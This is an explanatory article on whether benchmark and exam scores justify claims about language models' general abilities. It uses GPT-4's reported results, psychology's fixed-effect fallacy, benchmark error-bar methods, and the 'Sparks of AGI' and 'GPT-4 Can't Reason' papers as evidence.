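# Do benchmark scores support claims about a language model's general capabilities? The evidence from GPT-4 and its successors

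## What was claimed about GPT-4, and from which test scores

GPT-4, which the US company OpenAI released in March 2023, is a language model, a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Developers train a language model on a very large collection of documents to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and they usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. The text a user gives the model is called the prompt.

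Nobody can tell what a language model can do just by inspecting it, so developers and researchers test it. A test item is one question or task, together with a rule for scoring the answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of items that people use to compare models. The score is usually the model's accuracy, the share of items it answers correctly. For example, GSM-8K is a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses it to distinguish the parts of a benchmark. The ability to be measured is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task that stands in for this ability is to write a short answer to a word problem, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the correct answer.

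A benchmark score describes a model's performance on the items in the benchmark, as in "GPT-4 answered 92% of the GSM-8K questions correctly." A capability claim, such as "GPT-4 can do grade-school mathematics," is about a kind of task in general, including items that nobody tested. Most arguments over GPT-4's abilities are about whether its scores support capability claims.

### The scores OpenAI reported

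OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes the best-known claim about the model in its abstract, that GPT-4 "exhibits human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks". Its example is a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. Researchers later disputed how the GPT-4 figure was calculated. OpenAI's public announcement, *GPT-4*, published the same month, makes the claim in almost the same words.

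OpenAI's evidence came from exams written for people and benchmarks designed for language models. For the exams, it used recent official papers that were publicly available or practice papers from 2022–2023 study books it had bought. It hired contractors with essay-grading experience to grade the essays. It then combined the scores using each exam's own method, as closely as it could, and looked up the percentile, which is roughly the share of human test takers whom GPT-4 outscored. The benchmarks included MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI compared GPT-4's benchmark scores with those of other models, not people, so the phrase "human-level" is based on the exams.

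| Test | What it contains | GPT-4's score | Comparison OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | licensing exam for US lawyers | 298 / 400 | about the 90th percentile |
| SAT Math | US college admission test | 700 / 800 | about the 89th percentile |
| AP English Literature | exam for US high-school students | 2 / 5 | 8th to 22nd percentile |
| AMC 10 | school mathematics competition | 30 / 150 | 6th to 12th percentile |
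| Codeforces | programming contests | rating of 392 | below the 5th percentile |
| MMLU | multiple-choice questions, 57 subjects | 86.4% | 70.7% for the best outside language model |
| HumanEval | short programs in the language Python | 67.0% | 26.2% for the best outside language model |
| GSM-8K | grade-school word problems | 92.0% | 58.8% for the best outside language model |

OpenAI's full list of exam results has 34 rows, 26 of which include a percentile. GPT-4 reached the 80th percentile or higher on 16 of those 26. It scored below the median on four (the three low results above and AP English Language), even at the top of the reported percentile range. OpenAI's statement that the model performed at human level on the majority of the exams is therefore a fair description of this list. But OpenAI chose the list, and 15 of the 26 exams are Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which US high-school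 students take for college credit. A list with more programming contests and mathematics competitions would have led to a different verdict on the same model.

Programming shows the problem within a single field. Besides HumanEval and Codeforces, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on practice problems from the website LeetCode. The model solved 31 of 41 easy problems (about 76%), 21 of 80 medium ones (about 26%) and 3 of 45 hard ones (about 7%). All of these are correct measurements of something one could call coding ability. Choosing one of them, or some average, as the right figure requires first deciding which programming tasks it should represent. The full set of possible items that the tested ones stand for is called the item population. Bean and colleagues describe the items of any benchmark as in effect a sample from such a population. OpenAI defined no such population for "professional and academic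 benchmarks" as a whole.

The scores also depend on how the tester runs the test. The Codeforces rating of 392 is an average over ten contests, each of which OpenAI simulated 100 times. In about half of the simulations the model solved nothing and got a rating of zero, while its best single contest gave a rating of around 1300. For GSM-8K, OpenAI put five worked examples into the prompt and had the model write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. It had also included some of GSM-8K's practice questions in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI advised readers to treat the 92.0% as something between a score on an unfamiliar kind of task and a score after special preparation.

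Taken literally, OpenAI's claim of human-level performance for GPT-4 concerns benchmarks, and it is fairly careful. In the same sentence, OpenAI concedes that the model is "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios". It also lists among the model's limitations simple reasoning errors that seem out of keeping with its competence in so many fields. But the claim is easily read as one about general ability, because benchmarks and exams are named after abilities. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted by the journalist Ananya in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, objects that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability does not show that a model is better than they are at the ability itself. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, similarly conclude from experiments with GPT-4 that accuracy on standardised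 tests is not enough to establish general capabilities.

### Five steps from a score to an ability

It helps to divide the gap between a score and an ability into five steps of generalisation, each of which extends the score to something the tester did not try. A question that Ball and colleagues put to GPT-4 can illustrate all five. They generated lists in which every entry was either "mango" or "peach", and asked how many times "mango" appeared. Suppose a tester asks this about 100 different lists of 20 words each, and a model gets 90 right.

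1. To a rerun of the same items. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same 100 lists might yield 87 correct answers tomorrow, or 94.
2. To new items of the same kind. With two possible words in each of 20 places there are 2^20 lists, a little over a million, and the tester has tried 100.
3. To other wordings or inputs. The tester could put the list first and the question after it, replace the fruit with "airedale" and "aspidistra", as Ball and colleagues did, or make "mango" more frequent than "peach". Someone who can count would hardly notice the change.
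4. To other tasks that need the same ability, such as counting the commas in a paragraph or the late payments in a table. Only at this point does the claim become "the model can count".
5. To real use. A shopkeeper pastes in a stock list with misspellings and two sizes of crate, and wants to know how many mangoes to reorder.

A score can support one step without supporting the next. The first two steps are matters of ordinary statistics, at least if the tester draws the items at random from a defined population. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different draw of questions could have given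 a different result. Two models may therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy when there is only weak evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy.

Adding items makes the estimate at the second step more precise, but it doesn't help with the third, fourth or fifth step if every new item has the same form as the old ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with an imagined coding benchmark whose authors copied the items from a popular tutorial website. The top models are those whose training data included the website, and their scores come from memorised solutions. The ranking of models hardly changes from one run to the next and the benchmark passes every internal check, yet the conclusion that these models can code is false.

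Bean and colleagues give an example closer to practice. AIME, a US mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A researcher who uses these problems as a benchmark therefore learns little about how well a model would solve the same problems with larger numbers. Rerunning the competition or using a new edition would not reveal a weakness there.

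The steps run from narrow to wide, but a wider step can be tested before the narrower ones. If shopkeepers used the model for a month and someone checked their orders, the result would be direct evidence about the fifth step for that kind of shop, whether or not the model counts well in other settings. A wide claim may also lack support at the narrow steps. OpenAI ran most of its exams only once, and the results in its exam list come from three versions of GPT-4, the earliest from December 2022. A single run may matter little for a long test such as MMLU, but it could matter a good deal for an exam section with three essays.

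Each later section covers evidence about particular steps. Statistical theory applies mainly to the first two steps, experiments that reword questions or change their numbers apply mainly to the third, correlations between benchmarks to the fourth, and trials with people at work to the fifth.

Social scientists call an ability such as reasoning a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct is a quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability people take it to measure.

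Stanford AIMS Lab treats validity as a property of the interpretation people attach to a score, so whether a benchmark is valid depends on the claim its score is used to support. For example, GPT-4's 92.0% on GSM-8K may be good evidence that it could solve short word problems of a familiar kind, but much weaker evidence that it could reason mathematically.

### GPT-4 and its successors

Outside researchers can no longer repeat the early experiments on GPT-4 through OpenAI's standard service, so they have to rely on the published results. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models the company is withdrawing, the first public version of GPT-4 shut down on 26 March 2026, and OpenAI scheduled the remaining version of the original model to follow on 23 October. GPT-5, from 2025, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, and OpenAI recommends a GPT-6 generation model in its place.

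The newer models are far more capable, but their developers still infer abilities from scores in the same way. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 as "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks of AI capability". The same sentence, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*, also claims exceptional performance in whole fields, including software engineering, knowledge work and scientific research. In September OpenAI presented a new model as the most intelligent in the world. *GPT-6 Astra* supports this with scores that include 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests abstract reasoning in unfamiliar environments. In the same announcement, OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date.

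Astra's results are also uneven, though at a much higher level. The Next Web (2026) lists a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and a score of 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 37.3% for the previous model. OpenAI also says that Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Those solutions are direct evidence that the model can contribute to such work, but how well it would do on other problems or in other fields still has to be inferred.

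## Statistical theory: when tested items can stand for a larger population

Psychologists encountered the problem of generalising from test items about sixty years before NIST wrote about it for language models. In a typical experiment on language, a researcher shows people a list of words and records how quickly or accurately they respond. Both the people and the words are samples. By the 1960s psychologists routinely calculated whether a result was likely to hold for other people, but hardly anyone calculated whether it was likely to hold for other words.

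### The argument from nouns and verbs

Coleman raised the point in 1964, and the psychologist Herbert Clark made it famous in a 1973 article that named the mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". The argument rests on a thought experiment by Coleman, which Ball and colleagues retell in their work on GPT-4.

Two experimenters study how well people do some task with words, such as spelling them or typing them quickly. Experimenter A believes that people do better with nouns than with verbs, and experimenter B believes the opposite. Assume that both are wrong, and that people do equally well over all English nouns and all English verbs.

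1. A picks some nouns and some verbs at random, recruits participants and gives everyone the same words.
2. The participants do better with A's nouns. The difference is statistically significant, meaning that the luck of which people turned up would rarely produce one so large. A concludes that people do better with nouns.
3. B picks different nouns and verbs, also at random, recruits participants and finds a significant difference in favour of verbs. B concludes that people do better with verbs.

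Both experimenters did their arithmetic correctly, and both would probably get the same results with new participants if they used the same words. A happened to pick some easy nouns or awkward verbs, while B happened to pick some hard nouns or easy verbs. Each result holds for the words tested but not for nouns and verbs in general.

Testing more people does not help, as an invented example shows. Suppose that nouns and verbs take equally long to type on average, that typing times vary from word to word with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, and that an experimenter uses 20 nouns and 20 verbs. The choice of words alone will then typically put the two lists about 16 milliseconds apart. With ten participants, differences between people may well hide a gap of that size. With several thousand, the experimenter can measure the gap very precisely and will almost certainly call it significant,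 wrongly concluding that nouns and verbs in general differ in typing time.

A factor in an experiment is a fixed effect if the conclusion is only about the values tested. It is a random effect if the analyst treats those values as a sample from a larger population, so that their variation adds to the uncertainty. A and B both correctly treated participants as a random effect, but they treated words as a fixed effect in their calculations and then drew conclusions about all words. The fixed-effect fallacy is to generalise beyond a factor's tested values while leaving their variation out of the uncertainty.

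Every experimenter has to ignore some factors. Ball and colleagues give the example of the colour of the experimenter's socks, which nobody repeating the experiment needs to match. But no simple procedure shows which details can safely be ignored, so researchers have to rely on judgement, and judgement formed from experience with people may be a poor guide to language models.

In a benchmark, repeated runs of the model take the place of the participants. Asking GPT-4 the same 40 questions a thousand times measures its accuracy on those questions almost exactly, but the repetition gives no information about how well they represent other questions.

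### How often the usual tests mislead

Clark wrote that "almost everyone" in language research committed the fallacy, as quoted in the Dutch journal *Tijdschrift voor Taalbeheersing. Jaargang 27*. How much harm this did depended on how often the usual tests produced a significant result where there was no real difference. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson (1976) estimated this by simulating results, applying the tests that psychologists used and counting the false positives.

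Psychologists had two such tests, called F1 and F2. In F1, the researcher averages each participant's results over the words and checks whether the difference would hold for other participants. In F2, the researcher averages each word's results over the participants and checks whether the difference would hold for other words. Forster and Dickinson found that in extreme cases either test could exceed its intended rate of false positives by a factor of at least 10, so a researcher who meant to accept a 5% risk of a false positive could have a real risk of 50%.

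Many researchers thought they were safe if both tests came out significant. Forster and Dickinson showed that this rule also lets through too many false positives. The reason is that each test allows for one kind of luck at a time, while in the experiment the luck of the people and the luck of the words add up. Clark's remedy was to combine the two results into a single, stricter one:

min F′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2)

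With about 30 participants and 30 words, a value of F1 or F2 above roughly 4.2 is significant at the 5% level. If both equal 7, both are significant, but min F′ is 49/14 = 3.5, below the 4.0 required for significance. Schuurman (2011) gives an example in which F1 was significant and F2 nearly so, but the combined test gave a p-value of 0.195, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five.

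Forster and Dickinson found that the stricter test, min F′, is very conservative when the words hardly differ in difficulty, so a researcher who relies on it then will miss real differences. They recommended checking first how much the items vary and choosing the test accordingly.

### From words to tasks and laboratories

In *The generalizability crisis* (2020), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni argued that the fallacy extends far beyond words. According to the paper, psychologists regularly treat participants as a random effect but seldom do the same for other things they generalise over, such as stimuli, tasks and research sites. Yarkoni's basic requirement is that a verbal claim and the statistical calculation behind it refer to roughly the same set of possible observations. If the claim is much broader, the significance test does not test it.

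Yarkoni gives the example of an experiment in which some participants read words about cleanliness and others read neutral words. All of them then judged how wrong the actions in a set of short stories were. From the result, one might conclude that "cleanliness reduces the severity of moral judgments". That conclusion covers stories, words and ways of making people think of cleanliness in general, but the experimenter tried only one set of stories, one set of words and one method. A claim about a language model's capabilities can go beyond its evidence in the same way. "GPT-4 can do grade-school mathematics" covers every sort of problem and every way of asking, but a score's margin of error typically accounts only for the choice of items.

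Having few items is as serious a weakness in a study as having few people. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain-scanning experiments, notes that most researchers would question a study that compared five highly variable people with five others, yet many accept one that compares five pictures with five other pictures.

One objection to this argument, which Schuurman mentions in a summary of the debate, is that researchers seldom pick their items at random. Experimenters look for words of a suitable length and frequency, and benchmark authors look for questions with answers that are easy to grade. A statistical model that treats the items as random draws from a population therefore starts from a false assumption.

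The assumption is false for most benchmarks, but a researcher who treats the items as fixed and still makes a claim about other items is assuming something even less plausible, that a different set would have given exactly the same result. Yarkoni's requirement suggests that it is better to choose the calculation according to what the researcher wants to generalise over, however the items were found. The critics are right, though, that a random-effects calculation allows for luck in the choice of items but not for bias. Mathematics problems written to avoid awkward numbers, as the AIME's are, differ systematically from mathematics problems in general, and a margin of error does not account for that difference.

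The psychologist Daniel Lakens, who reviewed Yarkoni's article for the journal that published it, made a more philosophical objection. He argued that scientists start with a general hypothesis, derive a prediction from it and try to refute it, as the philosopher Karl Popper recommended, rather than generalising from their data. On this view, the claim about cleanliness was a hypothesis that passed a test, rather than a conclusion inferred from a handful of stories.

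Yarkoni replies in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)* that a successful prediction does not imply that the theory behind it is true. A failed prediction does refute the theory, if the experiment's other assumptions hold, but psychologists mostly report successful ones. Yarkoni parodies the inference from success with the argument that if God loves us all, the sky should be blue, and the sky is blue, so God loves us all. The inference would be valid if the result could occur only when the theory was true, which is almost never the case in psychology. A researcher could still argue that the theory is probably true because the result would be unlikely otherwise. But defending that premise requires ruling out other explanations, including some peculiarity of the materials, which brings back the problem of generalisation that Lakens wanted to set aside.

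The same reasoning applies to benchmarks. A high score on GSM-8K is evidence of mathematical reasoning only if a model without that ability would be unlikely to achieve it, and a model that had memorised very similar problems might well do so. Lakens's account fits failures better. If a model miscounts many short lists, the claim that it can reliably count any short list is false, however the tester chose the lists. But estimating how often the model miscounts short lists in general requires a representative sample of them.

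A third reply is that some experiments need no correction. Raaijmakers et al. (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argue that the ordinary F1 test is the right one when the experimenter has controlled for differences between items. For example, to test whether people read words faster in large print, an experimenter can show half of the participants "table" in large print and "river" in small print, and do the reverse for the other half. With this design, called counterbalancing, an easy word helps both print sizes equally. Coleman's experimenters could not have counterbalanced their words, because they could not present a noun as a verb, but they could have matched each noun with a verb of similar length and frequency.

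People who test language models get the benefit of this design whenever they give two models the same items. But the size of the difference can still vary from item to item. If large print helps a lot with long words and not at all with short ones, a different list of words would show a different average benefit. Likewise, one model may beat another on algebra and lose to it on geometry, so the gap between them depends on the mix of problems. A claim about items in general therefore still needs a correction unless the difference is about the same size on every item.

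### When treating items as fixed is right

R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* cautions that treating items as fixed "is not always an error". Doing so is correct when the conclusion concerns only the tested items. This applies when someone asks whether GPT-4 would have passed one particular exam paper, or when a company wants a model to answer the same 50 customer questions every day. It also applies to a test that covers the capitals of all US states, which leaves no other items to generalise to. The only remaining uncertainty is whether the model would answer differently if asked again.

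Developers also have good reasons to use fixed items. An engineer who changes a model and reruns the same 500 tests can see whether the change broke anything. A problem arises only when someone applies the result to programming in general but keeps the margin of error calculated for those 500 tests, which is too small for the broader claim.

### Benchmark items as draws from an unseen population

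For claims that do go beyond the tested items, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the calculations. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, asks the reader to suppose that a benchmark's n items are random draws from an infinite, unseen population of possible items. The quantity of interest is the model's average score over that whole population. The average over the n tested items is an estimate of it, and the standard error is the typical distance between the two:

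SE = √(Var(s) / n)

Var(s) is the variance of the scores on individual items, a measure of how widely they spread. If the model gets either 0 or 1 on each item and answers a share p of them correctly, the formula becomes:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a large benchmark, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If a tester repeatedly drew new items and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

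Miller also divides the variance into two parts. The item variance measures how much the model's average score differs from one question to another, since some questions are harder than others. A tester could find each average by asking the same question many times. The answer variance measures how much the scores of single answers to a question differ from the model's average for that question. The variance of the overall score is the sum of the two, divided by the number of items. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the answer variance but not the item variance.

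In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from 0 on the hardest item to 1 on the easiest. The item variance is then 1/12 and the answer variance 1/6. For a 100-item benchmark, these variances give the following standard errors.

| Answers per item | Error as a measure of accuracy on these 100 items | Error as a measure of accuracy on the population |
|---|---|---|
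| 1 | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 2.9 points | 4.1 points |
| 4 | 2.0 points | 3.5 points |
| no limit | 0 | 2.9 points |

The middle column applies to the first step of generalisation, to a rerun of the same items, and the right-hand column to the second, to new items. With enough reruns, a tester can remove almost all uncertainty about the 100 items, but the error for the population never falls below 2.9 points unless the tester adds more items. Four answers to each of 100 questions are also not 400 independent results, because each set of four answers shares a question.

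Some testers try to remove the answer variance by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word. Miller advises against this unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. Suppose the model's chance of being right on a set of true/false questions is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. At zero temperature, it always gets a question right if that chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. Reruns now agree perfectly, but the item variance has tripled, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce the error. The change may also shift the score. If the chances are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, average accuracy rises from 67% to 75%.

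The formulas above also require the items to be independent, which they aren't in many benchmarks. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions about it wrong. Miller's correction adds a term for how strongly scores within each group of related questions vary together. The term is zero when those scores are unrelated, and it grows until, when they vary together perfectly, each passage counts as a single observation. When Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a factor of 3.05, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The error rose by a factor of 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and by only 10% on RACE-H, another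 reading test.

The uncertainty in GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU depends on which population the score is meant to describe. If the roughly 14,000 questions were independent draws from that population, the 95% interval would be only about 0.6 points either side. But the questions come from 57 subjects, so for a claim about academic subjects in general, including those MMLU leaves out, the sample size is closer to 57 than to 14,000. How much wider the interval should be depends on how much GPT-4's accuracy varied between subjects.

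Comparing two models is easier than measuring one, as long as both answer the same items. The analyst takes the difference between the two scores on each item and calculates the standard error of those differences. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out, much as it does in a counterbalanced experiment. In terms of the two models' separate errors:

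SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

If two models' scores on the same items have a correlation of 0.5 and equal standard errors, comparing the models item by item improves precision as much as doubling the number of items would. The standard error of the comparison still includes how much the difference between the models varies from item to item, as it should for a claim about new items.

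Miller illustrates this with two imaginary models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, and trails by about 3 points on both HumanEval and MGSM. A reader who counted wins would choose Dreadnought, but only Galleon's lead on MATH is statistically significant by the paired calculation. On HumanEval, the confidence interval for the difference runs from 7.2 points in Dreadnought's favour to 1.0 in Galleon's.

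### GPT-4's HumanEval score with its margin of error

HumanEval has 164 items, and GPT-4's 67.0% corresponds to 110 correct programs. The standard error is

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 164) = 0.037

or 3.7 points, and 1.96 times this is 7.2. If the 164 items were independent random draws from a population of similar problems, the data would fit a true accuracy anywhere from about 60% to 74%. Since the calculation uses single answers scored as 0 or 1, the margin includes both kinds of variance, from the choice of problems and from the luck of each answer.

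A margin of error of 7 points is small enough to support some of the conclusions people drew in 2023. The best outside model in OpenAI's comparison had scored 26.2%, and GPT-4's lead of 41 points is about eight standard errors even in an unpaired comparison, so the choice of problems cannot explain it. Against a rival that scored 72%, GPT-4's result would have been weak evidence about which model was better, because two models with scores in this range have to differ by about 10 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant, or by about 7 points for a paired one if their scores on each problem have a correlation of 0.5. To measure GPT-4's accuracy to within 1 point, OpenAI would have needed some 8,500 problems.

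HumanEval's problems are not a random sample of all short programming tasks, so the calculation's condition does not hold exactly. The figure of 7 points is therefore best read as the uncertainty that would remain if the problems had been chosen without bias.

### Small benchmarks

Miller's interval relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell-shaped curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept this approach for benchmarks with thousands of items, but show that with fewer than a few hundred, methods based on the theorem usually understate the uncertainty, often dramatically. Small, specialised benchmarks have become common because expert questions are expensive to write.

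The method can break down when a model gets nearly every question right. Suppose a model correctly answers 49 of 50 difficult physics problems. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.0 points and an interval of 98% plus or minus 3.9, which runs from 94.1% to an impossible 101.9%. If the model got all 50 right, the formula would give a standard error of zero, which would wrongly imply that 50 questions are enough to prove the model never makes a mistake.

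The formula estimates the spread of the scores from the observed accuracy, and near 100% one error more or less changes that estimate a great deal. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids this problem. It includes every possible true accuracy for which a result as far away as 49 out of 50 would not be surprising, given the spread that this true accuracy implies. Here it runs from 89.5% to 99.6%. It excludes 100% because a model that was always right would not have missed a question. It also extends lower than the usual interval, so the result is compatible with an error on about one question in ten.

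If a model's true accuracy on such problems is 98%, it will get all 50 right about 36% of the time. Whenever it does, the usual formula will give an interval from 100% to 100%, which misses the true value. Over many such tests, the formula's 95% interval would contain the true value only about 64% of the time, compared with about 92% for the Wilson interval.

The same difficulty arises near 0%. GPT-4 solved 3 of 45 hard LeetCode problems, which gives a usual interval from slightly below zero to 14% and a Wilson interval from 2% to 18%. For HumanEval, the two methods agree to within half a point, even though its 164 items are below the threshold that Bowyer and colleagues propose. The usual formula works tolerably at this size for a single score well away from 0% and 100%.

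The imagined model got 49 of 50 questions right, and even the bottom of its Wilson interval would be a high success rate on difficult problems. The uncertainty matters more when comparing models. If another model got 46 right, the test would not show clearly which was better. On a test this small, a single error in the answer key can also change a score by 2 percentage points.

### What the interval leaves out

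All these intervals account for chance in which items were drawn and, in most cases, for chance in the model's answers. The tester held everything else constant, so the intervals do not include its effect. The HumanEval interval applies to short Python problems in OpenAI's format, with its prompt and scoring. It does not cover a reworded request for the same program, a problem in another programming language or a change to a large existing program.

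Even with perfect random sampling, the usual margin of error applies only to the population sampled. When Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the mangoes in lists of two fruits, a computer drew each list at random from a population of known size. The margin of error was therefore correct for lists of that kind, with those two fruits and that wording of the question. Ball and colleagues point out that it is only a lower bound on the uncertainty of the broader claim that GPT-4 can count items in a list, because rewording the question or changing the words in the list may also change the accuracy. They say that one could not rule out a true margin of plus or minus 30 points, since the amount of variation from these sources is unknown. A test with a single wording cannot show how much the wording matters, so a tester who wants a margin that covers other wordings has to test some of them.

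## Chosen examples: "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" and "GPT-4 Can't Reason"

Two well-known 2023 papers on GPT-4's general abilities did not rest on a benchmark score, so they had no margin of error to calculate. Both print and discuss GPT-4's answers to problems invented for the purpose. From this kind of evidence, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, concluded that GPT-4 was an early form of general intelligence, while *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023) concluded that it could not reason at all.

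### Microsoft's new tasks

Bubeck's group tested an early version of GPT-4 before its public release and described the results in the 155-page *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. In a March 2023 interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, Bubeck gave several reasons for not relying on standard benchmarks. One was contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. The researchers did not know exactly what GPT-4's training data contained, so it might have included any public benchmark. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from Google, contains a hidden code that a model should be able to reproduce only if it was trained on the files, and GPT-4 could reproduce it. Bubeck also considered the existing benchmarks too easy and thought tests with one right answer were of little use for judging a film review or a conversation.

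Bubeck sees a different weakness in exams written for people, which don't test abilities that every human candidate has. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and outscored every human user of the practice website on the Amazon interview. But the interviews did not test whether a candidate would remember their work the next day, and GPT-4 began each session with no memory of earlier ones.

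The researchers therefore looked for difficult questions with no ready answer online. Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* reproduces one of them, a request to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable way. The puzzle was supposed to require an understanding of the physical world. GPT-4 proposed laying the book on a flat surface, arranging the eggs on it in evenly spaced rows, placing the laptop on the eggs, putting the bottle, closed and empty, on the laptop, and standing the nail on the bottle cap, point up.

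GPT-4's idea of spreading a laptop's weight over nine eggs is sensible, but one of its explanations is wrong. It wrote that the nail's sharp tip would stop the nail from rolling off, when the tip was pointing up. A benchmark item would have a rule for scoring such an answer, but here readers have to judge it themselves.

The example that most impressed Bubeck was a unicorn that he asked GPT-4 to draw in TikZ, a language in which mathematicians write code to produce diagrams. The drawing was abstract but recognisable, with a head, a horn, legs and a tail. Bubeck was fairly sure that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online, and said that further experiments had confirmed that the model drew it unaided. He concluded that GPT-4 "really understands what is a unicorn".

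Bubeck also described failures. In one puzzle, GPT-4 had to change a single digit in a sum to alter the result in a specified way. Solving it requires trying the options, but GPT-4 picked a digit almost at random and then made more mistakes in justifying its choice. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the model "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of artificial general intelligence, a term for a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. Outside experts could not verify the examples because they had no access to the version the group had tested. Microsoft described the public version as less powerful.

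### Arkoudas's 21 problems

Arkoudas also avoided benchmarks, partly because of contamination and partly because most reasoning tests use multiple-choice or yes/no questions, which a model can answer correctly without having a sound argument. Arkoudas therefore wrote most of the 21 problems from scratch, altered some familiar ones to make them harder to recognise, and questioned GPT-4 about its explanations. The paper prints the conversations, with comments on the errors. It is mainly about deduction, or drawing conclusions that must be true if the premises are.

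In one problem, a woman called Mable has her heart rate measured at 9 AM and her blood pressure measured at 7 PM, and dies at 11 PM. Arkoudas asked whether she was alive at noon, and GPT-4 replied that nobody could say definitively. In another, five blocks stand in a stack, the second from the top is green and the fourth is not, and GPT-4 had to say whether a green block sits directly on a block that isn't green. The answer is yes. If the third block is green, it sits on the fourth, which isn't. If the third isn't green, the second sits on it. GPT-4 tried two colourings, misread one of them and answered that there wasn't enough information.

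In a third problem, Arkoudas gave GPT-4 eleven even numbers and asked how many subsets add up to 37. The answer is zero, because even numbers never have an odd sum. GPT-4 answered four, and when Arkoudas asked for the subsets, it listed some that contained numbers outside the set. After several corrections, it produced three genuine subsets, with sums of 36, 36 and 38.

GPT-4 solved none of the 21 problems. Arkoudas concluded that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning", but left open whether a later system might do better.

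### One success, one failure and the missing count

The two papers disagree less about GPT-4's behaviour than their titles suggest. Bubeck said in the interview that the model could solve Olympiad-level mathematics problems yet make elementary-school mistakes when adding two numbers, and Arkoudas acknowledged "occasional flashes of analytical brilliance". They interpreted this very uneven performance differently. Bubeck's group took the successes as a sign of what GPT-4 was and treated the failures as limitations, while Arkoudas took the failures as decisive. He argued that if a person made such mistakes, even a long list of flawless answers would only raise the suspicion of memorising or cheating.

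The value of a chosen example as evidence depends on whether the claim is that a model can do something once, that it does so at a certain rate, or that it has the ability in general.

| Claim | What one success shows | What one failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this task at least once | The claim is true, unless the answer was a lucky guess or a copy | Very little, since the next attempt may succeed |
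| The model does it at a certain rate, such as 80% of the time | The rate is above zero | The rate is below 100% |
| The model has the ability in general | Some support, and more if the task is hard to do without the ability | The ability, if the model has it, is not perfectly reliable |

The unicorn is good evidence for a claim of the first kind, since nobody writes working code for a recognisable unicorn by luck. One drawing is enough to show that GPT-4 could produce a unicorn, but not how often it would succeed with a giraffe or a bicycle. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, objected to this kind of generalisation, saying that Microsoft's paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims" (quoted in Siebel School's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage*, 2023).

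To estimate a model's success rate, readers need to know how many attempts the published examples were chosen from. If a model solves half of all new logic puzzles, someone who tries 42 of them can expect about 21 successes and 21 failures, enough examples for a paper arguing either that the model can reason or that it can't. Single examples are even less informative. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, and a model that succeeds 95% of the time has the same chance of at least one failure.

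Arkoudas warned that GPT-4's answers could vary from one run to the next and reported that the errors "tend to be robust", but did not say how many attempts were made. When asked several times to count the 27 negation signs in front of a letter, GPT-4 gave widely different answers, including 50 and 54. All of them were wrong, which is stronger evidence than a single wrong answer.

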